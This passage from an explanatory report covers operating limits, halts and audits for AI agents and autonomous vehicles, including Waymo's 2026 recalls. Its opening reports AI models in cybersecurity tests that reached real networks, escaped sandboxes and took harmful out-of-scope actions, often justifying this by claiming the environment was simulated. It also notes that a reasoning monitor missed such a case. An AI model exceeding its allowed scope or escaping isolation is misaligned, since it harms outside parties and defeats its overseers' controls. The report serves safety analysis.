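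Anthropic had assumed that a design constraint, network isolation, was in place, but the isolation existed only as a statement in the prompt. That statement may have made matters worse by giving the models a reason to treat real computers as part of the exercise. Anthropic accepts that the models might have acted differently if the prompt had told them they had internet access.

Other limits were missing too, so the tests relied on isolation. The prompts did not specify which systems the models were allowed to attack. Nobody checked every route to the internet beforehand or monitored the logs in real time. Anthropic had also left off the safeguards that block cyberattacks in its public products, which is normal when testers want to measure everything a model can do.

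In July, Anthropic considered the incidents closer to an operational failure than a failure of the models. By September, it had concluded that it had relied too heavily on what the models wrote about their own beliefs. It now also blamed the models for interpreting evidence in ways that justified continuing and for pursuing the task even when this could cause harm.

Anthropic's researchers reached this view partly by rerunning sections of the incidents with altered evidence. Claude Opus 4.7 had recognised that its target was a real company but assumed the company was part of the exercise. When the researchers added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, the model went ahead significantly less often. Claude Mythos 5 had repeatedly written that it was in a simulation. Clearer signs of a real network made little difference to its actions, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

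These reruns suggest that a written scope would have helped with Opus 4.7, but a later test was less encouraging. Anthropic built a simulated exercise that the models could solve only by going outside the stated scope. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in about 80 percent of attempts, and two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, did so in about 30 percent. Anthropic designed the exercise to tempt the models, so these are not failure rates for everyday work. The newer models also acted only after writing, correctly, that the environment was simulated. Even so, the results are a strong argument against relying on a written scope when breaking it could harm outsiders.

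Anthropic stopped all its cybersecurity tests on 23 July, the day it found the first signs of internet access. It has since hardened its test environments and expanded its monitoring. Outside partners must now meet set requirements before running unreleased models without the usual cybersecurity safeguards.

The company also checked whether its monitors would have caught the three incidents it reported in July. New monitors that block actions as they happen reliably caught the incidents in this check. A monitor that reads a model's written reasoning afterwards missed the Mythos 5 incident because it relied on the model's mistaken claim that the environment was simulated. A blocked network connection does not have this weakness because it works regardless of what the model writes.

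Some tests need an internet connection, though. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) mentions a separate incident in which the UK AI Security Institute deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access and the model took unauthorised actions online. Tests like that need narrower limits, such as a list of the addresses the model can reach.

### OpenAI's network limits, and what a halt can do

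In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had escaped an isolated test environment through a previously unknown software flaw. The models then reached the live systems of Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and data.

In August, OpenAI said it was tightening sandboxing, network access and permissions across its research systems after an unreleased model reached external systems during internal cybersecurity tests, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026). It also paused its largest planned reinforcement learning run while it strengthened its safeguards.

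A network limit applies all the time, even when no one has noticed a problem. A company can also build an emergency halt that cuts off a model's output, but it works only once someone gives the order.

Suppose a company can stop a model within 35 seconds of the order, but its monitor takes five minutes to raise an alarm and a manager takes ten minutes to decide. The model then runs for 15 minutes and 35 seconds. A faster halt would barely help, because the halt takes up less than 4 percent of that time. Halting automatically on the clearest alarms would remove most of the delay in those cases, because the model would stop without waiting for the manager.

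A halt is most useful against harm that builds up over time. It could have cut short Anthropic's hours-long test runs if anybody had been watching. It would not have helped Replit's user, because a single command deleted the database. Staging writes or withholding permission protects against that kind of harm.

Stopping an agent can also create a hazard. If the complaints agent halts after paying a refund but before recording it, the next agent may pay the customer again. Databases commonly avoid this kind of problem with transactions, which make a group of changes together or not at all. The agent's minimal risk condition should leave no change half-finished. The company should also disable the agent's logins in case another program is still using them.

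### Operating envelopes for agents

Several researchers have tried to adapt the car industry's operational design domain (ODD) to AI systems in general. In the earliest proposal covered here, *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (2023), Khlaaf argues that nobody can assess a general-purpose model for every conceivable task. Khlaaf wants AI developers to assess each intended application, just as aviation authorities certify a particular aircraft design rather than aircraft in general.

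Khlaaf's AI operational design domain has five categories: the application, the people involved, the ways harm can arise, protected characteristics such as age or disability, and the organisation's assets. For the complaints agent, the category of people would include the staff who read its reports and the customers whose records it opens. These categories help analysts find risks, but they do not set limits on what the agent may do.

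#### The agent operational envelope

Tuan and Sanyal (2026), in *Toward Pre-Deployment Assurance for Enterprise AI Agents*, define something closer to a boundary. Their agent operational envelope is a tuple, an ordered list of five parts:

*E* = ⟨Π, Σ, Φ, Γ, Λ⟩

Their worked instance is an agent that helps a US financial company detect money laundering:

| Part | Meaning | Value for this agent |
|---|---|---|
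| Π | Permitted actions | Flag suspicious activity, file two kinds of official report, escalate a case. It may not approve loans or make trades. |
| Σ | Subjects it may reason about | Money laundering, customer identity, sanctions |
| Φ | Safety properties that must always hold | Never tell a customer about a suspicious activity report. Always verify identity before opening an account's records. |
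| Γ | Regulations | US rules on financial crime and related official guidance |
| Λ | Level of autonomy, from 0 to 3 | 2: act alone within the limits, and escalate when uncertain |

A run stays inside the envelope if, at every step, the action is in Π, the subject is in Σ, and every condition in Φ and Γ holds. An agent that tries to approve a loan leaves the envelope immediately, and the company can prevent this by withholding the loan tool. Other parts of the envelope are harder to enforce. Software can check whether a message went to a customer, but judging whether the message hinted at a report requires interpreting the text.

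Some rules also need more detail before a program can check them. Tuan and Sanyal give the example of a rule that an agent must "eventually" file a report after any transaction above $10,000. Without a deadline, the agent never breaks the rule, because it could always file later. A usable version must specify how many days the agent has.

An agent can also make serious mistakes while acting within its permissions. At a Vietnamese bank, Tuan and Sanyal ran a screening agent alongside the normal process. The agent missed two matches with a UN sanctions list because a faulty rule dropped the accents from Vietnamese names. Checking names was the agent's job, so no list of permitted actions would have prevented the error.

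Tuan and Sanyal want companies to test an agent against its envelope before release. An agent that passes at least 95 percent of the scenarios would be approved, one that passes 80 to 95 percent would need a person's approval, and one that passes fewer would be blocked. Using only the overall pass rate could let a dangerous agent through. If five of 100 scenarios test whether the agent keeps suspicious activity reports secret, it could fail all five and still be approved because it passed the other 95.

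Of the four ODD-style proposals in this section, only this one includes an experiment, which measured the quality of the test scenarios, not whether the envelope keeps an agent safe. A language model wrote 1,800 scenarios using four methods, and another model call judged which of 125 regulatory requirements they covered. Scenarios based on a structured description of the industry and its rules covered 48.3 percent, compared with 45 percent for a prompt with extracts from the same material, 41 percent for a plain prompt, and 33.1 percent for scenarios built around invented user types. The structured method's leads over the two prompts were not statistically significant.

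Tuan and Sanyal's own standard is 95 percent coverage, so even the best method missed about half of what it should have tested. The software that would run the scenarios before each release and block agents that fail is still a proposed design.

#### SecODD for cyber defence

An agent that defends a company's network may have to act within seconds, and a wrong action can shut down the service it is protecting. *SecODD* (Kang, Yun and Choi, 2026) proposes an envelope with four dimensions: assets (𝒜), times (𝒯), data (𝒟) and responses (𝒫).

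ODD ⊆ 𝒜 × 𝒯 × 𝒟 × 𝒫

The formula means that the company approves combinations. It can let the agent isolate a test machine and send alerts about a live server without letting it isolate the live server. This avoids the dangerous combinations that separate ranges can permit in a car's ODD. Their example includes these values:

| Dimension | Authorised | Forbidden without further approval |
|---|---|---|
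| Assets | Test machines, sandboxed accounts | Live access roles, customer-facing services |
| Times | Normal supervised hours, approved quiet periods | Maintenance, migrations, change freezes |
| Data | Public, internal, low sensitivity | Sensitive personal data, trade secrets |
| Responses | Observe, alert, slow traffic, isolate one machine | Revoke logins across the whole organisation |

Kang and colleagues work through two hypothetical failures. In one, an agent sees a server renaming thousands of files, mistakes this for ransomware and isolates the server. The renaming was part of an approved migration that nobody had entered in the agent's envelope. They propose making the agent advisory-only whenever its information about planned changes is missing or out of date, and requiring two independent signs of ransomware before it isolates anything.

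The second remedy matters because SecODD allows exceptions. The agent can temporarily be permitted to isolate a live server if there are strong signs of ransomware and a recent integrity check. A false alarm could therefore allow an action that the envelope normally forbids. The company needs to base the exception on evidence from a source outside the agent, such as a second detection system.

Kang and colleagues worked through both cases only on paper and have not tested SecODD in a working security centre. The categories are hard to apply even on paper. Kang and colleagues define freezing a critical system's service account as a high-impact action, but in the ransomware example they put the agent that does this in the lower category, for reversible actions.

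#### Three layers of guarantees

In *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required*, Bensalem, Dong and colleagues (2026) put the ODD in the middle of a chain of checks. Each layer assumes that the previous layer's guarantee holds, and guarantees something to the next.

In one example, a language model directs a care robot to visit three residents' rooms. The user layer checks the plan against instructions and policy, and would reject a visit during rest hours. The operational layer checks whether the current situation is inside the robot's operational design domain, and drops Room 15 because of a clinical procedure there. It also sets how much freedom the robot has, including which tools it may use and how long it may run before a checkpoint. The functional layer monitors the robot's movement and stops it when a resident steps into the corridor.

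If the layers keep their guarantees with probabilities *p*₁, *p*₂ and *p*₃, the chance that all three hold is at least

*p*₁ + *p*₂ + *p*₃ − 2

If each of the three layers is 99 percent reliable, the lower bound on the share of safe tasks is 97 percent, which allows up to 30 unsafe tasks in every 1,000. Guaranteeing no more than one unsafe task in 10,000 requires the three failure rates to add up to at most one in 10,000. The bound holds whether or not the layers fail independently.

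Bensalem and colleagues argue that a single filter cannot do all this because the necessary information arrives at different times. For example, nobody can tell from the instructions alone that Room 15 will be closed. This is a good argument for checking at several stages, but a weaker one for using three separate components. They concede that one component could be enough if it reproduced the three stages internally.

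The larger difficulty is estimating the probabilities. Each step of an agent's run depends on the steps before it, so standard statistical methods don't apply directly. The estimates also have to be redone whenever the model changes. The paper argues for a position using illustrative figures and does not test a working system. The functional layer deals with collisions and force, so someone would also have to define its equivalent for an agent that only edits databases.

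### Open-ended work, combined tools and lost usefulness

Carmakers can list the types of road a vehicle is designed for, but a general-purpose agent's tasks are hard to list because people ask it for almost anything. Khlaaf proposes assessing one application at a time. This works for the complaints agent, but not for a platform on which thousands of employees build their own agents.

*Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues, 2026), a working draft, proposes instead that such a platform have a ceiling that no agent built on it can exceed. The ceiling would cap autonomy, make certain kinds of action unavailable in software, and keep each session away from data it has no authority to use. A bank could then let staff invent new tasks without listing them, while making sure that no agent could release a payment.

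This reply is convincing when the worst harm comes from a few recognisable actions. It is less convincing for an agent whose permitted work is itself risky, such as giving customers financial advice. Hsu and colleagues acknowledge that the ceiling does not measure the quality of an agent's work. For individual agents, they also propose safety conditions that an agent must pass regardless of its average score, which would close the gap in Tuan and Sanyal's pass rate.

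Tools that are harmless separately can also be dangerous together. The complaints agent needs to read addresses and send emails, but with both abilities it can send one customer's address to another. Twenty tools form 190 pairs and 1,140 groups of three, even ignoring the order of use. The same danger can arise when the tools are split among several agents. In an example from Hsu and colleagues, one agent retrieves data, a second prepares a transaction and a third submits it, although none could do the whole job alone.

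Hsu and colleagues propose testing connected agents as one system and recording what they can do jointly. Testers will still miss some combinations, so it helps to limit the channels through which the system could cause harm outside it. If the email tool can write only to the customer who made the complaint, and can include only that customer's details, the company does not need to predict how the agent might end up sending somebody else's address. Every other outgoing channel needs a similar limit, and an agent with open internet access has too many to restrict individually.

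Tight permissions can also make an agent less useful. Safin and Balta warn that an agent with too many restrictions offers negligible practical benefit. Bensalem and colleagues note that a sufficiently cautious safety layer could block everything, but they also cite VeriGuard, a system that checks agents' actions against verified policies, which cut the success rate of attacks to nearly zero without substantially reducing the share of tasks completed.

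The time people spend on approvals depends on which actions need them. Suppose the complaints agent proposes 400 refunds a day and a person takes a minute to check each one. Checking them all takes six hours and 40 minutes, which may be most of the time the agent was supposed to save. If a tenth of the refunds exceed £50 and the company checks only those, checking takes 40 minutes, and the daily cap limits the loss from the rest.

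Requiring approval does little to limit an agent if the reviewer always approves. Hsu and colleagues would classify an agent by how its reviewers behave. If the logs show reflexive approval, they would treat the agent as one that acts without step-by-step approval, even if its settings require it. They suggest occasionally inserting harmless but incorrect proposals to see how many the reviewers catch.

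The company could also let the agent investigate faults and draft changes for staff to apply. *Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps* (Bilal, Crowcroft and colleagues, 2026) reviews research on agents that help run computer networks and cloud services. According to the review, the evidence is comparatively strong for agents that read data and diagnose faults, and much less complete for agents that change configurations or carry out repairs. An agent that finds the faulty setting and writes the correction may save an engineer most of the work, even without permission to apply it.

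## Auditing whether the limits hold

Some of Anthropic's cybersecurity tests could reach the internet, though the company believed it had cut them off. One attempt to reach an outside address from those tests would have revealed the mistake. An audit makes checks like this systematic. For aircraft maintenance firms, EASA's *Annex II to ED Decision 2022/011/R* (2022) defines an audit as a "systematic, independent, and documented process" for gathering evidence and judging how far a firm meets its requirements.

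That definition doesn't cover whether the requirements are good. An auditor of the delivery robots' curfew should ask whether the limit follows from a hazard and has its boundary in the correct place, whether the mechanism operates or the staff follow the rule, and whether the limit makes harmful events rarer.

A limit can do well on one of these questions and badly on another. Uber's ban on phones was right, but some test operators broke it. MCAS was in force on both of the Boeing 737 MAX aircraft that crashed, but it wrongly relied on a single sensor. Tesla's 2023 Autopilot update was installed on nearly all the recalled cars, but that does not show it worked.

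AI auditors often don't check whether the limit is right. According to Khlaaf, most assessments of algorithms examine a system's general properties without considering its operating envelope. An auditor working that way could report that the robot's vision system recognises 99 percent of the kerbs in a set of photographs without checking how many of the photographs show kerbs at dusk.

### Evidence for a sensor and for a curfew

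Suppose the delivery company has fitted depth sensors to half its fleet and keeps the other half under the curfew. The auditor needs different evidence for each:

| | Design constraint: halt at unmeasured edges | Operational limit: curfew |
|---|---|---|
| **Is it right?** | The hazard analysis, the stopping-distance calculation and the test data behind its figures | The hazard analysis, and a map of where and in what light robots have fallen |
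| **Is it in force?** | Code and settings on robots in the street, fault-injection tests, change records | Logs of light and return times, exits from the envelope, interviews, spot checks |
| **Does it work?** | Falls per 1,000 deliveries, and any rise in robots stopped in roads | Harmful events per 1,000 deliveries, by day and by night |

To check the code, the auditor can compare a cryptographic hash of each robot's software with that of the approved version. A hash is a short fingerprint that changes if anybody alters the file. Change records show who altered a setting and why, for example that an engineer made the halt less sensitive after complaints about late deliveries.

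In a fault-injection test, the auditor causes a fault on purpose and watches what happens. Unplugging the depth sensor is an easy test, because the software receives no reading and should halt. A harder test feeds the software a constant signal for flat ground, which looks like a normal reading. The auditor should also test some faults together, since mud can cover two sensors at once.

To check the curfew, the auditor needs logs of when each robot returned, because departure times would not show which robots came back in the dark. A year with no recorded exits from the envelope may mean that everyone complied, or that the software never detects an exit. The auditor can test the detection by taking a robot over the boundary under supervision. Interviews help explain the logs. If three dispatchers, interviewed separately, each give a different account of what to do with a late robot, the company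 has not made the rule clear.

An auditor can test an AI agent's permissions by trying to exceed them. For the complaints agent, the auditor would use the agent's own login to try to delete a test record, pay a refund above the cap and email the wrong customer. The company should keep the logs of these attempts, and of the agent's normal work, somewhere the agent cannot edit them.

### How many trips to check

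If a fraction *p* of all trips break the curfew, the chance that *n* randomly chosen trips include no breach is

(1 − *p*)ⁿ

With *p* at 5 percent and *n* at 59, this comes to 4.8 percent. A fleet with a breach rate of 5 percent or more would therefore pass such a check less than one time in 20, which is what it means to be 95 percent confident that the rate is lower. Lower rates need much larger samples:

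| Breach rate to rule out | Trips needed, with no breach among them |
|---|---|
| 5 percent | 59 |
| 1 percent | 299 |
| 0.1 percent | 2,995 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 299,572 |

If no trip in the sample has a breach, dividing 3 by the number of trips gives an approximate upper bound on the breach rate at 95 percent confidence. To allow for one breach and still rule out a rate of 5 percent, the auditor needs a sample of 93 trips. The auditor must set the sample size and the number of breaches allowed beforehand, because anyone who keeps adding trips until the result looks acceptable will eventually pass a bad fleet.

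The calculation assumes that every trip is equally likely to be in the sample. Suppose 100 of the company's 10,000 monthly trips break the curfew, all of them among the 400 trips that start in the last hour before sunset. An auditor who checks 59 morning trips will find nothing, however many months the problem lasts. An auditor who picks 59 trips at random from the whole month has a 45 percent chance of finding at least one breach, and one who picks them at random from the 400 late trips is practically certain to find one. Auditors should therefore sample the risky groups separately, and apply the breach rate they find in each group only to that group.

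Fifty-nine trips from one afternoon would also be a poor sample, because one dispatcher probably handled them all. And the auditor has to be able to recognise a breach. If the log misses half of the breaches, 59 clean trips rule out only breach rates of 10 percent or more.

Samples of this size usually miss rare, severe breaches. Suppose a robot drives over an unmeasured edge on one trip in 100,000, or about once every ten months for this company. A sample of 299 trips has a 0.3 percent chance of including such a trip. To rule out that rate, the company would need 30 months of deliveries without such a breach.

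The problem is worse for robotaxis. Cruise estimated that collisions like its 2023 crash happen once every 10 million to 100 million miles. Ruling out those rates takes about 30 million to 300 million miles without such a collision. According to the California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle’s April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026), Waymo drove 61.5 million miles between 2023 and the third quarter of 2025. If Waymo had no such collisions over that distance and its software stayed the same throughout, that record would rule out a rate of one per 10 million miles but not one per 100 million.

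The company can check some limits without sampling. A short program can compare every robot's return time with the time of sunset. The auditor is then free to sample things that take a person's time to check, such as worn brakes or video of a remote operator at work. For rare dangers, a fault-injection test is better than a sample because the auditor creates the situation instead of waiting for it.

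### Counting harmful events

It is easiest to tell whether a limit works when harm is common. If a city averages six harmful events a month at night and a curfew does nothing, the chance of a month without any is about 1 in 400, so one quiet month would be good evidence of a change. Serious injuries are much rarer. If they average one every ten months, a company has a 55 percent chance of going six months without one even if its new limit is useless.

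Companies also tend to impose limits after an unusually bad month, and the next month would probably have been better anyway. A fairer test would introduce the depth sensor in a few cities at a time, in random order, and compare them with the cities that don't have it yet. The company should count events per delivery, since a limit that halves the number of trips will usually reduce accidents even if the remaining trips are no safer.

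Near misses provide more data than injuries do. In October 2026, the European Commission presented research on measures that might give early warning of danger, according to a summary by GlobalAutoRegs, a site that tracks vehicle regulation. The researchers used driving records with 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes. The gap to the vehicle ahead distinguished crashes from normal driving with a score of 0.883, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. That is a good score, but predicting which fleet will have a crash is harder than telling a crash from normal driving. The measure also doesn't help with accidents that involve no vehicle ahead, such as a robot falling off a kerb.

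### Who audits, and with what powers

#### UL 4600

UL 4600 is a voluntary American standard for autonomous products, first published in 2020. The developer writes a safety case, which is a structured, evidence-backed argument that the product is acceptably safe. An assessor independent of the development team then looks for hazards the argument omits and claims that lack evidence. This review is suited to judging whether the limits are right.

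The standard also calls for safety performance indicators, which measure whether a claim in the safety case still holds after release. If the safety case includes the claim that the robot halts at every unmeasured edge, one indicator could be the number of edges it crosses without a depth reading. UL 4600 does not set a crash rate that every product must meet. Because the standard is voluntary, the assessor has no legal power to demand records or stop a release.

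#### European Union

Regulation (EU) 2022/1426 requires the maker of a fully automated vehicle to get approval before selling it. The maker must describe the vehicle's operational design domain (ODD) and show by analysis how the vehicle will avoid or reduce hazards. It may leave confidential parts of that analysis out of its submission, but must let the approval authority inspect them.

The authority spot-checks the safety argument and tests the vehicle on a track and in real traffic. It also simulates faults in individual units and checks how the vehicle handles difficult situations, such as reaching the edge of the ODD or losing the remote operator. Manufacturers may use simulations for some of the evidence, but not in place of the required physical tests. They must also show that the vehicles will not increase overall risk compared with human driving.

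A separate audit covers the manufacturer's safety management system, its processes for finding and correcting dangers throughout a vehicle's life. The resulting certificate lasts at most three years, during which the manufacturer must carry out independent internal audits, for example every two years, and report safety-relevant occurrences to the authorities. In March 2026 the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) extended the safety management requirements beyond suppliers. Manufacturers now need arrangements with every organisation that helps to develop, make or deploy the system, including a taxi company that runs the cars.

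#### United Nations

The UN's vehicle forum adopted two new sets of rules on automated driving in June 2026. Both require audited safety management systems, and manufacturers must keep monitoring and reporting on their vehicles' performance, according to UN News (2026).

One set of rules, a regulation for countries that approve vehicles before sale, is not yet in force. The United Nations (2026) notified governments of it on 30 July. It will take effect unless more than a fifth of the participating countries object within six months, so the earliest start date is the end of January 2027.

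The other is a global technical regulation, and each country decides how to put it into its own law. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a law firm's summary of the draft, describes periodic independent audits, internal and external. According to Sidley, the United States, where manufacturers certify their own vehicles, will almost certainly not copy the text into its regulations.

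Japan's representative told a UN meeting in March that the drafts rely more on safety management, the safety case and reports from the road than on tests with pass marks, according to the session report on GlobalAutoRegs. This approach lets authorities assess very different designs, but two authorities could reach different verdicts on the same car. In October, Britain listed requirements in the UN regulation that lack matching provisions for assessing them. The European Commission proposed common rules for the audits, measurable criteria for the events that companies must report, and a clearer process for using those reports to trigger a review of the approval.

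#### California

California's rules took their present form in April 2026. California DMV's *Article 3.8. Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* requires a manufacturer to certify that its vehicles are designed so that they cannot drive themselves outside their ODD. The manufacturer must also describe its safety case, which the Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) may ask outside experts to review. The rules do not require an independent audit.

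The California DMV relies on reports and on its power to ask questions. Companies file quarterly figures on miles driven and on vehicles stuck in traffic lanes. They report crashes under a federal order, which, according to a government filing on OMB.report, gives them five days if someone is killed or taken to hospital, a vulnerable road user is hit or an airbag goes off. The DMV can also demand details of any trip outside the vehicle's operational design domain. If a company misleads it or a fleet becomes dangerous, the DMV can suspend the permit or, according to its *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026), restrict the fleet's size, location, speed or use in bad weather.

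These reports should fill a gap. Until now, according to the California State Assembly, the department learned about stuck vehicles only from social media and the news. During a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025, Waymo's cars stopped 1,593 times for two minutes or more. But the new definition covers only vehicles that somebody has to retrieve or drive away, so many stops like these might not count. Companies must report hard braking during testing, but not once they have a permit for commercial service, when they usually have far more vehicles on the road.

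Police can now issue a notice when a driverless car breaks a traffic law. The officer leaves it in the car after a traffic stop, and the manufacturer has 72 hours to pass it to the DMV. According to the Assembly's paper, a notice carries no set penalty, and police have no clear way to check that the DMV received it.

### Whether audits reduce harm

The best evidence on auditing comes from ordinary workplaces. *Randomized Government Safety Inspections Reduce Worker Injuries with No Detectable Job Loss* (Levine, Toffel and Johnson, 2012) compared 409 workplaces that California's workplace safety agency had randomly chosen for inspection with 409 similar ones that were eligible but not chosen. Injury rates fell by 9.4 percent more at the inspected workplaces, and the cost of injuries fell by 26 percent more.

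Because firms were selected for inspection at random, the inspected firms are unlikely to have been more careful to begin with. But the inspectors visited in person and could impose fines, so the study supports that kind of inspection more than a review of documents. The review by Dyreborg and colleagues reports a similar short-term effect for inspections, but from only one study, which may not be independent of this one.

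A second experiment tested auditors who did not depend on the firms they audited. In Gujarat, India, factories chose and paid the private auditors who measured their pollution. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports a two-year trial at 473 factories, run with the state regulator. For about half of them, the regulator assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and had some of their measurements repeated. In the second year, it also paid them more for accuracy.

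Under the old system, auditors often reported pollution just below the legal limit when the true level was above it. Under the new system, auditors were 80 percent less likely to report a plant as compliant when it was not, and the plants cut their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations. The regulator made all the changes together, so the trial can't show which mattered most.

Neither study involved autonomous systems. Faults in a vision system are harder to spot than an unguarded blade, so a software audit might have a smaller effect than 9.4 percent. The Gujarat result probably applies better to autonomous systems, because an auditor of robots who needs next year's contract has the same reason to be lenient.

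### Paper compliance, paid auditors and new software

A company's records can be perfect even when its robots are unsafe. A maintenance worker might sign for 30 brake inspections in ten minutes, and an auditor who only reads the forms would pass them all. An auditor can catch this by picking robots off the street at random, measuring their brakes and then comparing the results with the forms. It also helps to check the times on the forms.

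Evidence can also mislead when the company controls what an investigator sees. California revoked Cruise's permit after claims that the company had paused its crash video before the part where its car dragged a pedestrian. Manufacturers in California must now certify that each vehicle stores sensor data in a form nobody can alter, and must keep that data for three years. But the rule covers only the 30 seconds before a collision, and Cruise's car dragged the pedestrian afterwards, so an investigator would still have to ask for the rest of the recording.

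*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) proposes public registers of AI auditors' conflicts of interest, a waiting period for people who move between auditors and the companies they audit, and limits on selling those companies other services. It notes that many experts on the most advanced AI hold shares in the companies that build it, so finding qualified auditors without a stake may be hard. A register discloses an auditor's dependence on the company but does not end it. Having somebody else choose and pay the auditor, as in Gujarat, does more to reduce that dependence.

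Software can change the day after an audit. In California, an autonomous vehicle manufacturer needs approval before it extends its service to new areas, changes its operating hours or removes a restriction, such as one on driving in bad weather. It could install a new vision system that detects pedestrians at half the distance the old one did without prior approval, as long as the permitted area, hours and conditions stayed the same, because software updates alone do not require it.

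Raising the top speed by up to 15 miles per hour also requires no approval. With a reaction delay of half a second and braking at 4 metres per second squared, going from 35 to 50 miles per hour nearly doubles a car's stopping distance, from 38 metres to 74.

The EU's rules are stricter on this point. The vehicle's software must identify its own version, and the manufacturer must change that identification whenever an update alters a function the regulation covers. Changes to the sensors require further assessment by the authority.

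A company can apply the same idea to its own audits by tying every result to a software version. If the delivery company updates its robots every two weeks, each version makes about 5,000 trips. That is enough to rule out a breach rate of 0.06 percent, but too few to rule out a rate of one in 100,000. For dangers that rare, the company has to repeat the fault-injection tests before each release and install the update on a few robots first.

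Some newer cars use a single AI model for the whole task, from camera image to steering. Japan warned in October that such systems make it hard to see how the car reached a decision or to find the cause of an accident. An auditor would learn little from reading the code of such a model, so the evidence has to come from tests, logs and any limits enforced outside the model.

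## Restricting use after an incident, and deciding when to lift the restriction

If a delivery robot rolls off a kerb one night and injures a cyclist, the company can impose a curfew the same evening. The curfew is only an interim restriction, so the company also has to decide when to end it. The work usually goes in this order:

1. Restrict use, so that the robots stay out of the conditions in which the accident happened.
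2. Find the cause.
3. Change the design to remove it.
4. Validate the change by testing it on the original accident and on similar situations.
5. Lift the restriction in stages, beginning with a few robots, streets or hours.
6. Watch for the same kind of event, and restrict use again if it returns.

After use is restricted, each step depends on the one before. For example, if engineers blame the cameras for falls that worn brakes caused, the new cameras may pass every test, but the robots will keep falling.

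On the day it imposes the curfew, the company should write down what would justify lifting it. If the company waits six weeks to decide, a manager who wants the night business back may find almost any test result encouraging.

Three series of incidents at Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, show how such restrictions work in practice. They are well documented because US manufacturers must report safety defects to the regulator, NHTSA, and recall the vehicles. Waymo can carry out a recall without bringing the cars into a garage, since it owns them and can send them new software or maps. Waymo writes the reports itself, so they are better evidence of what it did and when than of how well its remedies worked.

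### Flooded roads

On 20 April 2026, a Waymo car drove into a flooded lane in San Antonio, Texas, during extreme weather, according to Insurance Journal's *Waymo Recalls Thousands of Robotaxis Over Risk of Entering Construction Zones* (2026). According to Waymo's account in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), the car had no passengers and the road had a speed limit of 40 miles per hour. The car detected water that might be too deep to cross, but its software responded wrongly by slowing the car down and continuing.

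Waymo restricted its whole fleet of 3,791 driverless cars the same day. It used weather controls and map changes to keep them from driving when and where faster roads were more likely to flood. These technical controls let Waymo enforce an operational limit without waiting for new driving software.

Weather controls would not help with a burst water main on a sunny day, and the restriction targets only faster roads. Waymo also loses rides whenever heavy rain makes flooding likely, including on roads that stay dry.

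Waymo's Safety Board decided on a recall four days after the incident. Waymo was still developing the final remedy when it filed its report on 6 May. NHTSA wrote to Waymo on 11 May that the company had not supplied a remedy and must file an amended report (*ADS Software May Allow Vehicle to Drive onto a Flooded Roadway*, 2026). Neither document sets a date for the final fix or a condition for lifting the restriction. The two documents are good evidence that a company can restrict a large fleet within a day, but they do not cover how the cars performed in later storms, so they do not show whether the restriction kept the cars out of water.

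A successful interim restriction can also delay the redesign, because the incidents stop and the engineers move on to more urgent problems. A regulator that keeps asking for the final remedy makes this less likely.

### Freeway work zones, April to July 2026

Waymo went further through the sequence after its cars began driving into roadworks. The company describes two groups of incidents in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), which Waymo amended on 2 July.

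The first group was in Phoenix, Arizona, where one car on 11 April and five on 19 April drove past ramp closure signs into planned freeway construction zones. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had put "operational mitigations" in place, including improvements to how its cars recognize and respond to closures.

On 18 May, seven Waymo cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones marking a closure and into freeway lanes with active construction. According to Waymo, the software had failed to recognise the construction zone, had given too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards, or both.

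Better information about planned closures might have prevented the Phoenix entries, but it does little to stop a car that treats a row of cones as passable. The April mitigations therefore addressed one cause of cars entering construction zones but not another. Waymo had lifted its restriction, at least in the Bay Area, before fixing the wider problem.

The company restricted freeway driving again on 19 May, this time until it could identify and address the root causes. SFist (2026) quoted Waymo as expecting to resume the routes "soon". SFist also quoted a passenger's post saying that his Waymo reached a closed stretch of freeway, sped up among construction trucks and drove away from the police. Waymo did not link the pause to that ride.

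Waymo began installing new software on 16 June. The update improved the cars' recognition of freeway construction zones and gave those zones priority over other freeway hazards. It also made cars slow down when they detected they might be in a construction zone, and improved their response to emergency vehicles there. Waymo also changed its operations so that staff could better identify planned closures and give more remote help to cars that had entered one.

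Waymo began to resume freeway driving on 25 June, 37 days after the second restriction. The last cars received the software on 29 June. The return seems to have been gradual, because on 29 July Holt (2026), in *Waymos are starting to run on freeways again*, still described it as just beginning. Waymo's filing lists the changes but describes no tests of them, so outsiders cannot use it to judge whether the company had good grounds for resuming freeway driving.

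### Eleven more entries and California's order

The cars entered closed lanes again in the autumn. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports that Waymo's next recall documents list eight incidents between 1 October and 6 November and three more on 9 November. The last three came after Waymo updated its software on 6 November to "reduce exposure to closed freeway lanes", according to *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles* (Wilkins, 2026).

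News reports give different dates for what followed, partly because the California DMV announced its order six days after imposing it. Paoletto (2026), in *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*, gives both dates. Waymo filed its recalls on a Thursday and announced them on the Friday, as Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) makes clear. Together, the reports support this order of events:

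| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 1 October to 6 November | Waymo cars enter closed freeway lanes eight times |
| 6 November | Waymo updates its software to reduce exposure to closed lanes |
| 9 November | Three cars enter a construction closure on Highway 101 near Burlingame |
| 10 November | A car tries to pass police who are holding back traffic on Interstate 280 |
| 11 November | California's order takes effect |
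| 17 November | The DMV announces the order, and Waymo says it has paused freeway rides elsewhere |
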